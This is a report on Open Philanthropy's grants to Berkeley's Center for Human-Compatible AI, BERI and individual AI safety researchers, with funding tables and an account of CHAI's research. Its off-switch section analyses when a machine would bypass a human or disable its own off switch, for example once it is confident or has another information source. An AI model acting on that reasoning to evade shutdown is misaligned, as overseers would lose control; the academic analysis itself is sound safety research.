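# Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, BERI and academic AI safety at Berkeley

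## The funder, the research centre and the support charity

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that decides how to give away money for a small number of very rich donors. In August 2016 it recommended a grant of about $5.6 million to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Later grants went to individual Berkeley professors and to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity outside the university that supports academic researchers. All the grants were meant to support AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from doing serious harm. Whether the money served that purpose depends partly on what each recipient does and partly on how a university spends a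 donor's money.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

The money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former reporter for the Wall Street Journal. By their own account in *Our Story*, they started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), ten months after the first CHAI grant.

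Formally, Open Philanthropy seldom awards grants itself. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and another body awards the money. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, which dates from before the renaming, lists the Good Ventures Foundation as the most common of these bodies, alongside donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor directs gifts to charities) and two affiliated organisations. Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's research. Tuna chaired the board of the company whose staff recommended grants, and Moskovitz was also a member. The word "recommended" therefore makes the two organisations sound more independent of each other than they were, since Open Philanthropy's staff usually chose the grant and Good Ventures paid for it.

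Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in the spring of 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organization, set out the reasons under the three criteria it applies to every cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He used the term for AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but worried that a global catastrophe could follow if someone misused such a system or if a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. On neglectedness, he knew of no large private funder working on these risks apart from Elon Musk, whose attention had moved to the new company OpenAI.

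Karnofsky's main doubt had been about tractability, and he conceded that work on a technology that might be a century away "could easily be futile". He changed his mind because of the shorter timeline and conversations with researchers who could name technical problems already worth working on. Even if the early research came to nothing, funding it would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. This field-building aim makes the grants harder to judge, since a centre could produce no useful theorem and still succeed if its students went on to do good work elsewhere.

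Karnofsky acknowledged weak points, including the risk of an echo chamber among close advisers and the effective altruism community, which tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent people whom it suspected of scepticism had declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards sympathetic researchers. Karnofsky also described the commitment as one of senior staff time more than money, because few projects were ready for funding. Open Philanthropy listed academic centres among the things it might fund, and it made the CHAI grant about three months later.

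The name change had to do with donors, not AI. For most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and outsiders treated the two as one. By 2025 that was no longer quite accurate, as Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025 by mid-November. Another reason for the change was that people kept confusing Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations.

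The "open" in the old name stood partly for transparency. In its early years the staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, but Coefficient Giving found that this "didn't scale well" as it grew. The full public explanation of the 2016 CHAI grant is an example of that early openness. The new website, launched with the new name, replaced the central grants database with a selection of featured grants for each fund. The Berkeley grants are a small part of the funder's giving. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* reports over $7 billion in grants since 2014, and CHAI's founding grant is less than a thousandth of that.

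### CHAI and BERI

Russell was already one of the best-known figures in the field for the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) names seven founding co-investigators and collaborators. Three were at Berkeley, the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths, who works on psychology and cognitive science. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. All but Griffiths were professors of computer science, and their careers did not depend on the new centre. The proposed topics ranged from how a machine could learn human values from text and video to how it should handle a goal containing a partly defined word such as "health".

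CHAI's *About* page gives the centre's aim as turning the general direction of AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". "Provably" refers to mathematical proof. CHAI hopes for theorems showing that if a machine solves a particular problem, under certain assumptions, people will be no worse off for having it. Such a theorem covers a mathematical model, and someone still has to show that a real system fits the model. CHAI lists Open Philanthropy as one of four sponsors, along with the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology research centre.

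The same page lists BERI as a partner organisation. BERI is a charity and, despite its name, is independent of UC Berkeley. It supplies university research groups with staff, services and equipment, so that researchers do not have to get everything through their university's offices.

### The idea the centre was founded on

Most AI research follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. For instance, a route planner minimises travel time, and a reinforcement learning system maximises a numerical reward. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, called this model a mistake, "despite all its achievements", because outside games and puzzles people can hardly ever state their objectives completely. In a common example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt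 out and cleaning it up again, for ever. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to stop anyone from interfering with it.

Russell's replacement is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. It learns about them from human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests, choices and even inaction.

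The formal version is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, June 2016) presented it under that longer name, so the central idea is older than the centre. In the game, a human and a robot act in a shared world. At each step both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and θ, one or more numbers representing the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, which it updates as it watches the human act.

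Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example from the paper, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose the person slightly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.52, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work would then conclude only that θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's first step earns only 1.00, a loss of 0.04, but the robot's step earns 3.2 more.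 Earlier methods for learning goals from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) assumed that people act as if no machine were watching, so they could not account for this kind of teaching.

### The off-switch argument

The best-known result of the programme concerns a machine that could disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine three options: act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −20.

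| Machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | If the action is worth −20 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who knows | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is the best option because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. The machine's uncertainty is useful only because someone can resolve it. A machine that replaced its uncertainty with the average, −2, would switch itself off and lose those 6 units.

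In general the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is the worth of the action, E means the average over the machine's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Confidence shrinks the incentive without removing it. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example, acting is worth 7 and deferring 9.

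In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. If the human in the first example decides wrongly with probability q, whatever the action is worth, deferring is worth 6 − 14q. At one mistake in ten that is still 4.6, and it stays above zero until q reaches about 43 percent. For the more confident machine, deferring is worth 9 − 11q and acting is worth 7, so acting is better once q exceeds about 18 percent. The more confident the machine is, the more reliable the human has to be for deferring to be the better choice. Refusing to defer is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off. But when an overconfident machine refuses to defer to a competent adult, that is the failure the argument was supposed to rule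 out.

The figure of 6 rests on these assumptions:

- The machine's only goal is what is good for the human.
- The human knows what the action is worth, understands what the machine proposes, and chooses accordingly.
- The machine really is uncertain. If it were sure of +10, acting and deferring would both be worth 10, and the slightest chance of human error would tip it towards acting.
- Asking costs nothing. If the delay cost more than 6 units, the machine would do better to switch itself off.
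- The human's decision is the only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flagged this one themselves, since a machine with another source might disable the switch, find out what it wants to know, and then decide.

The setup also has only one human, one machine and one decision. Designers cannot avoid these conditions by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with too little idea of what people want is not much use to them.

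### How a university research group gets its money

Work like this needs little equipment but does need people's time, which at an American university is funded from several sources. The professor in charge of a project, called the principal investigator, answers to the university and the funder for the work. The university typically pays the professor's salary for the teaching year. The professor raises money for most of the rest: summer salary, postdoctoral researchers, travel, computing, and above all PhD students, who do much of the research. A PhD student costs a stipend plus tuition and fees for about five years, and the money may come from the professor's grants, from teaching, or from a fellowship the student wins.

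Outside money comes mainly as sponsored grants and gifts. A sponsored grant pays for a stated piece of research on a stated budget and requires reports to the funder. A gift has at most a general purpose, and the professor can move it between people and projects with far less paperwork. Universities add overhead to sponsored grants, charging a percentage to cover buildings, administration and other shared costs. At large research universities the rate for federal grants has often exceeded 50 percent, while private foundations usually pay much less. Research with a budget of $100,000 costs the funder $150,000 at a 50 percent rate and $110,000 at 10 percent. Gifts generally carry a small fee or none.

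A funder can also choose how narrowly to direct a grant. A project grant supports the research of one or a few named professors. A centre grant goes to a whole centre, whose leaders divide it up, which makes it harder to trace any one result to the money. Groups also have more than one funder. When CHAI opened, Open Philanthropy listed Russell's other funding as roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. The lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a PhD student on a National Science Foundation fellowship.

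## The grant records: what was paid to CHAI and to individual professors, and why

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants directly to CHAI, worth $17,710,796 in all.

| Date | Amount | Term | Average per year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million | Launch the centre |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.10 million | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
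| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.39 million | Expand research and student training |

### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy justified the 2016 grant mainly as field-building. A centre would give researchers curious about AI safety a place to learn about and discuss it, and some of them might make a career of it. People already working on the subject could spend more time on it. Staff also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject as part of mainstream machine learning.

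Open Philanthropy also drew on its ongoing study of how earlier donors had built academic fields. Its impression was that successful donors had very often paid for new research centres. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because donors who failed may have founded centres just as often, and Open Philanthropy gave no figures for them.

The rest of the case was about Russell. Open Philanthropy staff knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that worried them, and they thought he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. If they were right, a funder who wanted a senior AI professor with these concerns to run a centre had hardly anyone else to ask. The grant therefore depended largely on Russell's judgement. Berkeley staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before publication, so it is unlikely to include any doubts about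 Russell or the university.

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money, because most of the existing grants were already committed or soon would be. The only other funder it knew of that might provide a large sum soon was the National Science Foundation, where Russell had applied for an "Expedition" grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That decision would not come until some months after January 2017, and the competition was stiff, so Open Philanthropy chose not to wait.

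Spread evenly, the Expedition grant would have provided $0.7 million to $1 million a year, not far short of Open Philanthropy's $1.11 million. If the grant had been awarded, Russell might have opened a similar centre a year or so later without Open Philanthropy. Otherwise, there would probably have been no centre for some time. The claim that the centre depended on new money presumably came from Russell, who had an obvious interest in making it, but it fits the figures. The claim applies only to the centre, because Russell's group was already working on assistance games and would have continued in some form.

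### The forecast

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later grow to about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant covered 56 to 74 percent of the first-year figure and about 16 percent of the later one.

At the time, Open Philanthropy was experimenting with recording numerical predictions about its grants so that it could check its judgement later. It gave a 50 percent chance that, two years on, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

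The spending condition was harder to meet. Open Philanthropy's grant provided $1.11 million a year, so CHAI needed about $890,000 a year from other sources to reach $2 million. The Leverhulme Trust provided about $150,000 a year, and Russell's other grants were mostly committed already. CHAI could also have met the condition by spending its main grant faster than planned, but at $2 million a year the $5.56 million would have lasted less than three years. This half of the forecast therefore depended mainly on whether Russell could raise more money.

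The reputation condition was easier to meet. It required a verdict of "reasonably good" from only one adviser, a low bar for a centre led by the co-author of the field's standard textbook. If staff thought this condition was 90 percent likely to be met, their overall forecast of 50 percent implies about a 56 percent chance for the spending condition.

The forecast came due in August 2018, but Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the outcome. Its explanation of the founding grant still includes the forecast without a result, and its short notices of the two later grants do not mention the forecast.

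Both halves probably came true, at least roughly. An estimate from late 2018, based on financial details that CHAI had shared, put the centre's 2019 budget at around $3 million. That was a plan for the following year, so it doesn't establish what CHAI was spending in August. On reputation, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CHAI in *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The recommendation cites Daniel Dewey's view that there was some evidence CHAI was helping the technical field grow. Its source is a set of suggestions for donors that Open Philanthropy's staff published in 2017. Dewey investigated grants for Open Philanthropy, including CHAI's 2019 supplement, and may or may not have counted as one of the technical advisers.

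Even a confirmed success would be little evidence that the grant had achieved its purpose, because a centre can spend $2 million a year and be well regarded without bringing any new researchers into the field.

### The supplement and the renewal

The $200,000 supplement was enough to fund roughly one student or postdoc for its two years. Open Philanthropy said only that CHAI planned to spend it on research by graduate students and postdocs.

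Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021, when about seven months of the founding grant's term remained. The original amount was $11,355,246. Open Philanthropy raised the listed figure by $600,000 in April 2024 and did not say why. The renewal more than doubled CHAI's average yearly support to $2.39 million, about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had once had in mind.

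Open Philanthropy published only a few lines about this much larger grant. Its only stated reason was that a longer commitment and more money would let CHAI expand its research and student training on the risks of advanced AI. The entry includes no budget or new forecast and, more seriously, no account of what CHAI had done with the first grant. In 2016 staff could only guess how a new centre would turn out, and they wrote out their guesses at length. By 2021 they had more than four years of evidence and had presumably formed a view of it, since they chose to double the money.

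Founders Pledge reports that Open Philanthropy recommended CHAI as one of the highest-impact organisations in the world working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). This shows that Open Philanthropy's staff thought highly of CHAI, but not why. Founders Pledge also recommended CHAI, but it relied on Open Philanthropy's expertise and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, so the two endorsements are not independent.

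### CHAI's other donors

Open Philanthropy was by far CHAI's largest donor. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community, lists the totals as of June 2022. Open Philanthropy had provided more than $17.1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy thus provided about 95 percent of the three donors' combined total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants largely on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

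That percentage leaves out the grants that Russell already held in 2016 from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and DARPA. Including them in full lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 85 percent. That figure is probably too low, because those grants supported Russell and his students rather than the centre itself. The totals also include money promised for later years.

CHAI's own notices report some of the smaller gifts. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced $799,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, slightly more than the EA Forum figure, while another $247,000 went to BERI for its work with the centre. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) lists $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from website donors combined. These two amounts total $20,076, equal to about three days of funding under the renewal.

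Little of the centre's own budget came from government. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) still described CHAI as supported by gifts from independent donors. The National Science Foundation paid for CHAI's first government-funded workshop, in October 2022. One hope in 2016 had been to give AI safety a secure place in mainstream computer science, where public agencies pay for much of the research, but six years later the centre still depended on one private funder.

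Open Philanthropy's five-year renewal grant to CHAI ended around January 2026, apparently with no publicly announced successor. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its Berkeley grants showed none to CHAI after 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which drew on money from both Moskovitz and Tallinn, included $297,000 for a healthcare AI project at Berkeley and $15,000 for a workshop there, but nothing for CHAI. In November 2026, CHAI was still inviting contributions on its *Donate* page, which named no major new sponsor.

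None of this proves that the money stopped. Coefficient Giving no longer publishes a full grants database, and university groups can often keep spending a grant after its nominal term ends. Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI indirectly. For example, it provided $1,050,000 over two years through BERI for CHAI's interns, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

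### Grants to individual professors

Open Philanthropy also funded the work of individual Berkeley professors. The earliest of the large project grants, described in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, dates from October 2017. It consisted of two gifts totalling $1,450,016 for a four-year project led by Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning. Each professor would spend about 20 percent of their time on the project, and four graduate students would work on it. The team planned to begin with robots whose objectives were specified incorrectly, such as a vacuum robot that dumps out its dirt, but could change direction.

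Two professors spending 20 percent of their time on the project for four years would contribute 1.6 years of work between them, while four students would contribute 16 years if they all stayed for the whole project. The funding came to about $362,500 a year, or $90,600 per student, and stipends, tuition and fees would probably have used up most of it. So Open Philanthropy was mostly paying for students, and in return two well-known supervisors agreed to direct some of their own and their students' attention to safety. This fits the stated goals, which included encouraging top researchers to work on alignment and building "a pipeline for young researchers".

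Most of the later project grants followed a similar pattern, until the computing grant of 2025.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | $1,450,016 over 4 years | Robots with wrongly specified objectives |
| 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 over 3 years | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | $1,111,000 over 3 years | Students working on robustness, value learning and combining preferences |
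| 2021 | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| 2021 | David Wagner | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| 2021 | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Adversarial robustness |
| About 2024 | Koushik Sen | $739,866 | A software engineering benchmark |
| 2025 | Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab | $775,000 | AI agents that work with and around people |
| 2025 | Jacob Steinhardt's lab | $2,587,634 over 3 years | Computing |

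These nine grants total $8,556,345, a little under half of what CHAI received directly. Several smaller grants, for a workshop, a course, a summer bootcamp and work on AI standards, add about $225,000.

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* describes Abbeel and Tamar using such models to make AI systems more reliable and their decisions easier for people to understand, with PhD students and summer undergraduates doing the work. Adversarial robustness is a system's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Steinhardt's first grant, as Open Philanthropy described it, was the closest in subject to CHAI's own programme, since it covered how machines learn what people value and how to combine different people's preferences. Sen's benchmark, which is further from that programme, measures how well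 AI systems do programming work. This helps people track what the systems can do but does not in itself make them safer.

The computing grant is the largest of the nine, at 30 percent of the total. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* says that Steinhardt, the lab's graduate students and other Berkeley affiliates will use the computing for safety research. The grant is worth more than CHAI's renewal pays in an average year. Experiments on large AI models need a lot of processor time, which by 2025 could evidently cost a university lab more than its students did. The grant also follows support from March 2022 that is missing from the list of grants to the university, so the table probably understates what Steinhardt's work received.

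### How a project grant differs from a centre grant

With a project grant, the funder chooses the professor and agrees on a starting topic. If the work disappoints, the funder can stop funding that professor without affecting anyone else. With a centre grant, the funder leaves most of these choices to the centre's leaders. In exchange, it gets things no single professor would normally pay for, such as administrative staff, a regular workshop, internships, and a named centre that students can apply to.

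According to Founders Pledge, by about the time of the renewal CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, roughly 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff. The 2019 workshop cost about $1,000 for each of its 85 attendees. In the 2020–21 academic year, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students. At $90,600 per student, the rate in the Levine and Dragan grant, 25 students alone would cost almost $2.3 million a year, nearly the whole of the renewal. So CHAI was probably paying only part of the cost of many of them, with fellowships, teaching and the professors' own grants covering the rest.

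The two kinds of grant overlapped. Dragan and Abbeel were both founding co-investigators of CHAI, and the grants they led or shared total $3.37 million, about 39 percent of the project money in the table. A student in Dragan's lab might have drawn on CHAI, the 2017 gifts and a federal fellowship in the same year. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* adds that the funder was also supporting the lab's work through a recent grant to BERI. It would be hard to credit a paper from such a lab to any one of these grants. Levine and Dragan could also change the topic of their project grants, and they owed Open Philanthropy no particular result.

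Open Philanthropy made similar grants at Stanford. It supported the computer scientist Percy Liang in 2017 and again in 2021, when it granted $1.5 million over three years. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records nearly the same hopes as for the Levine and Dragan gifts, that the money would speed up technical progress and build a pipeline of younger researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)* lists a smaller grant of $153,820 to Clark Barrett and the student Scott Viteri.

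### The grants of 2026

All of these grants are small by the funder's current standards. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 20 times what it had given CHAI directly since 2016.

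Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the group needs. The guaranteed $108 million is six times CHAI's direct total. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three. All three organisations are independent of any university.

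The funder's reasons have changed along with the amounts. In 2016 it wanted the standing of a university and a place to train new researchers. Coefficient Giving now thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it encourages the groups it funds to spend more on computing and pay competitive salaries, both of which universities find difficult. A PhD student who starts in 2026 will also not finish until around 2031, which could be too late if the shorter forecasts are right. Coefficient Giving says most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

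Resolution's research goals are fairly close to Russell's. It aims to produce theory and careful experiments that would justify more confidence in an AI system's alignment, much as CHAI wants proofs that a machine will benefit people. But Resolution contrasts its plans with work done "at academic speed", and offers salaries well above what universities and most nonprofits can pay. Its grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

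## BERI: spending for university researchers from outside the university

Resolution avoids the slowness of universities by staying outside them. BERI's founder had earlier addressed the same problem by leaving the researchers at the university and moving some of the spending out. Universities are used to paying professors and students, but a professor who wants a programmer for three months may have to get a post approved, fit it into the university's pay scales and advertise it, by which time the paper may be finished. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy staff explained their first grant to BERI by citing their impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. They offered no figures or examples, though the complaint is familiar among academics.

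### How the arrangement works

Donors give money to BERI, either for a particular group such as CHAI or for any group BERI takes on. Research groups apply to become collaborators, and many begin with a small trial. BERI itself hires the people and buys the items an accepted group needs, at no charge to the group. In a call for applicants, BERI listed equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and experts hired to help with research as things it could provide.

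If a PhD student needs a software engineer for two months, BERI can sign the contract and pay the engineer, who works with the student as a colleague would. The university doesn't employ the engineer, and the money never enters its accounts. BERI can also buy equipment for the group to use and keep ownership of it.

### Founding and regranting

Andrew Critch founded BERI in early 2017. According to the Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*, he also worked at CHAI, full-time from 2017 to 2021 and later for about a day a week. He therefore knew firsthand what CHAI lacked, but BERI's main client was his own employer.

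The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, was one of BERI's first donors. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) explains that Critch asked for $50,000. The fund gave the $14,838 it had at the time, and other donors made up the rest. The fund's manager knew Critch, and thought a body independent of any one university could help several groups and act faster. The manager had done little to check whether someone else would have paid.

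BERI soon took on the very different job of giving away a rich donor's money. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that Jaan Tallinn donated about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017. In January 2018 the programme awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area group that teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a permanent venue. Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on tax filings, lists 18 grants worth $5.9 million from 2018 to 2022.

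In 2019 BERI announced that it would hand this work to others. It passed on about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and closed the last of its old grants programme in 2022. BERI's total income in these years is therefore a poor measure of its support for universities. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

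### The grants for CHAI

Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to BERI for its work with CHAI.

| Date | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time employees and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers for one year and CHAI support for two |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster, other computing and a part-time administrator |
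| After February 2022 | $500,000, later listed as $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

Before the first grant, BERI had helped CHAI with web development and event coordination. Open Philanthropy thought BERI might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators. Part of the money was for BERI's core staff, who did the hiring and dealt with CHAI.

By 2019 the emphasis had moved to engineering. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* says that conversations with professors and students had persuaded Open Philanthropy that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers. Those conversations are better evidence than a general impression about universities, although most people would accept engineers they didn't have to pay for. Open Philanthropy then gave BERI $705,000 for hired researchers in November 2019, the same month it gave the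 university a supplement for CHAI.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant was for BERI to help create an in-house computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire someone part-time to help manage the cluster. The grant was slightly larger than the average yearly payment under CHAI's founding grant. BERI evidently kept ownership of at least some of the hardware. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which republishes the charity's tax filings, shows the value of BERI's equipment rising after the grant. For the end of 2024, it lists equipment that had cost $708,508, probably in large part the cluster. BERI had written the equipment down to $385,903 and was deducting about $175,000 a year. At that rate it will be worth nothing on paper by early 2027, and CHAI may need another donor to replace it.

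The size of the internship grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's notice still listed $500,000 over two years in April 2025, but Longterm Wiki lists $1,050,000. The higher figure may well be a later increase, since Open Philanthropy sometimes raised the listed amount of a grant, as it did with CHAI's renewal. No notice from the funder confirms this. The five grants total $2,985,050 with the lower figure and $3,535,050 with the higher one, which is 17 to 20 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly.

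### A grant split between the university and BERI

In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 to Berkeley and $59,400 to BERI to support Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab. Open Philanthropy's notice mentions the gift to Berkeley but doesn't explain the split.

The amounts suggest what each part was for. PhD students get their stipends and tuition through the university, and $775,000 would pay for between eight and nine student-years at the rate of the 2017 Levine and Dragan gifts. The $59,400 would pay a machine learning engineer for only about four months at the $170,830 that BERI's engineer received in 2024, so it was more likely for computing, software, travel or short contracts.

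Sending 7 percent of the $834,400 through BERI presumably reduced delays, and perhaps allowed a few purchases the university would have refused. Avoiding overhead was probably not the main reason for using BERI, since the university's share was a gift. Open Philanthropy could have given Berkeley the whole amount, and in principle the lab could have bought most of the same things.

### From one client to many

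BERI's work with CHAI became a model for other groups. BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and was working with 37 university groups by early 2024, according to BERI (2024). Open Philanthropy's grants also spread to other groups, and most of the money it sent through BERI went outside Berkeley's AI labs.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| CHAI and the InterACT Lab | $3,594,450 |
| AI standards, alongside a Berkeley cybersecurity centre | $1,013,000 |
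| MATS, a training programme | $6,320,705 |
| Stanford summer fellowships, 2022 | $400,000 |
| Projects at MIT, NYU and Oxford, and a test dataset | $275,000 |
| University collaboration programme | $70,000 |
| General support for BERI | $100,000 |

These grants total about $11.8 million, using the higher figure for internships. This excludes some support from 2020 and 2021 that later notices mention without giving an amount. Only 31 percent of the total supported AI safety at Berkeley, through grants for CHAI and the InterACT Lab.

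MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) accounts for more than half. Participants do supervised research for about ten weeks and attend talks and workshops. The programme began as a project with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The scholars meet researchers in the city of Berkeley, but the programme doesn't belong to the university. Open Philanthropy's support grew quickly. Good Ventures lists $195,000 in November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, and Good Ventures records $2,047,268 in November 2022. Open Philanthropy added $428,942 in June 2023, and Good Ventures recorded another $2,641,368 that November.

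The Stanford fellowships were similar but also covered dangers other than AI. Open Philanthropy supported them to match promising students with mentors working on existential risk.

The work on standards, meaning rules and procedures for managing the risks of AI systems, is harder to classify as Berkeley or non-Berkeley support. Open Philanthropy funded it through both BERI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which is part of UC Berkeley. Good Ventures lists $300,000 to BERI, apparently from April 2022, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $713,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates to February 2024. BERI's best-paid employee in 2024 was Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst, who received $231,045 including benefits, and these grants probably paid for much of that. If all the standards money counts as Berkeley support, the university's share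 rises to 39 percent.

The grants for individual projects elsewhere are much smaller. MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author on *The Off-Switch Game*, got $30,000 over three years. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* lists $100,000 for Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab, which was for biosecurity rather than AI safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative received $35,000. Open Philanthropy also provided $40,000 over three years for Samuel Bowman of New York University to develop a dataset for research on aligning language models.

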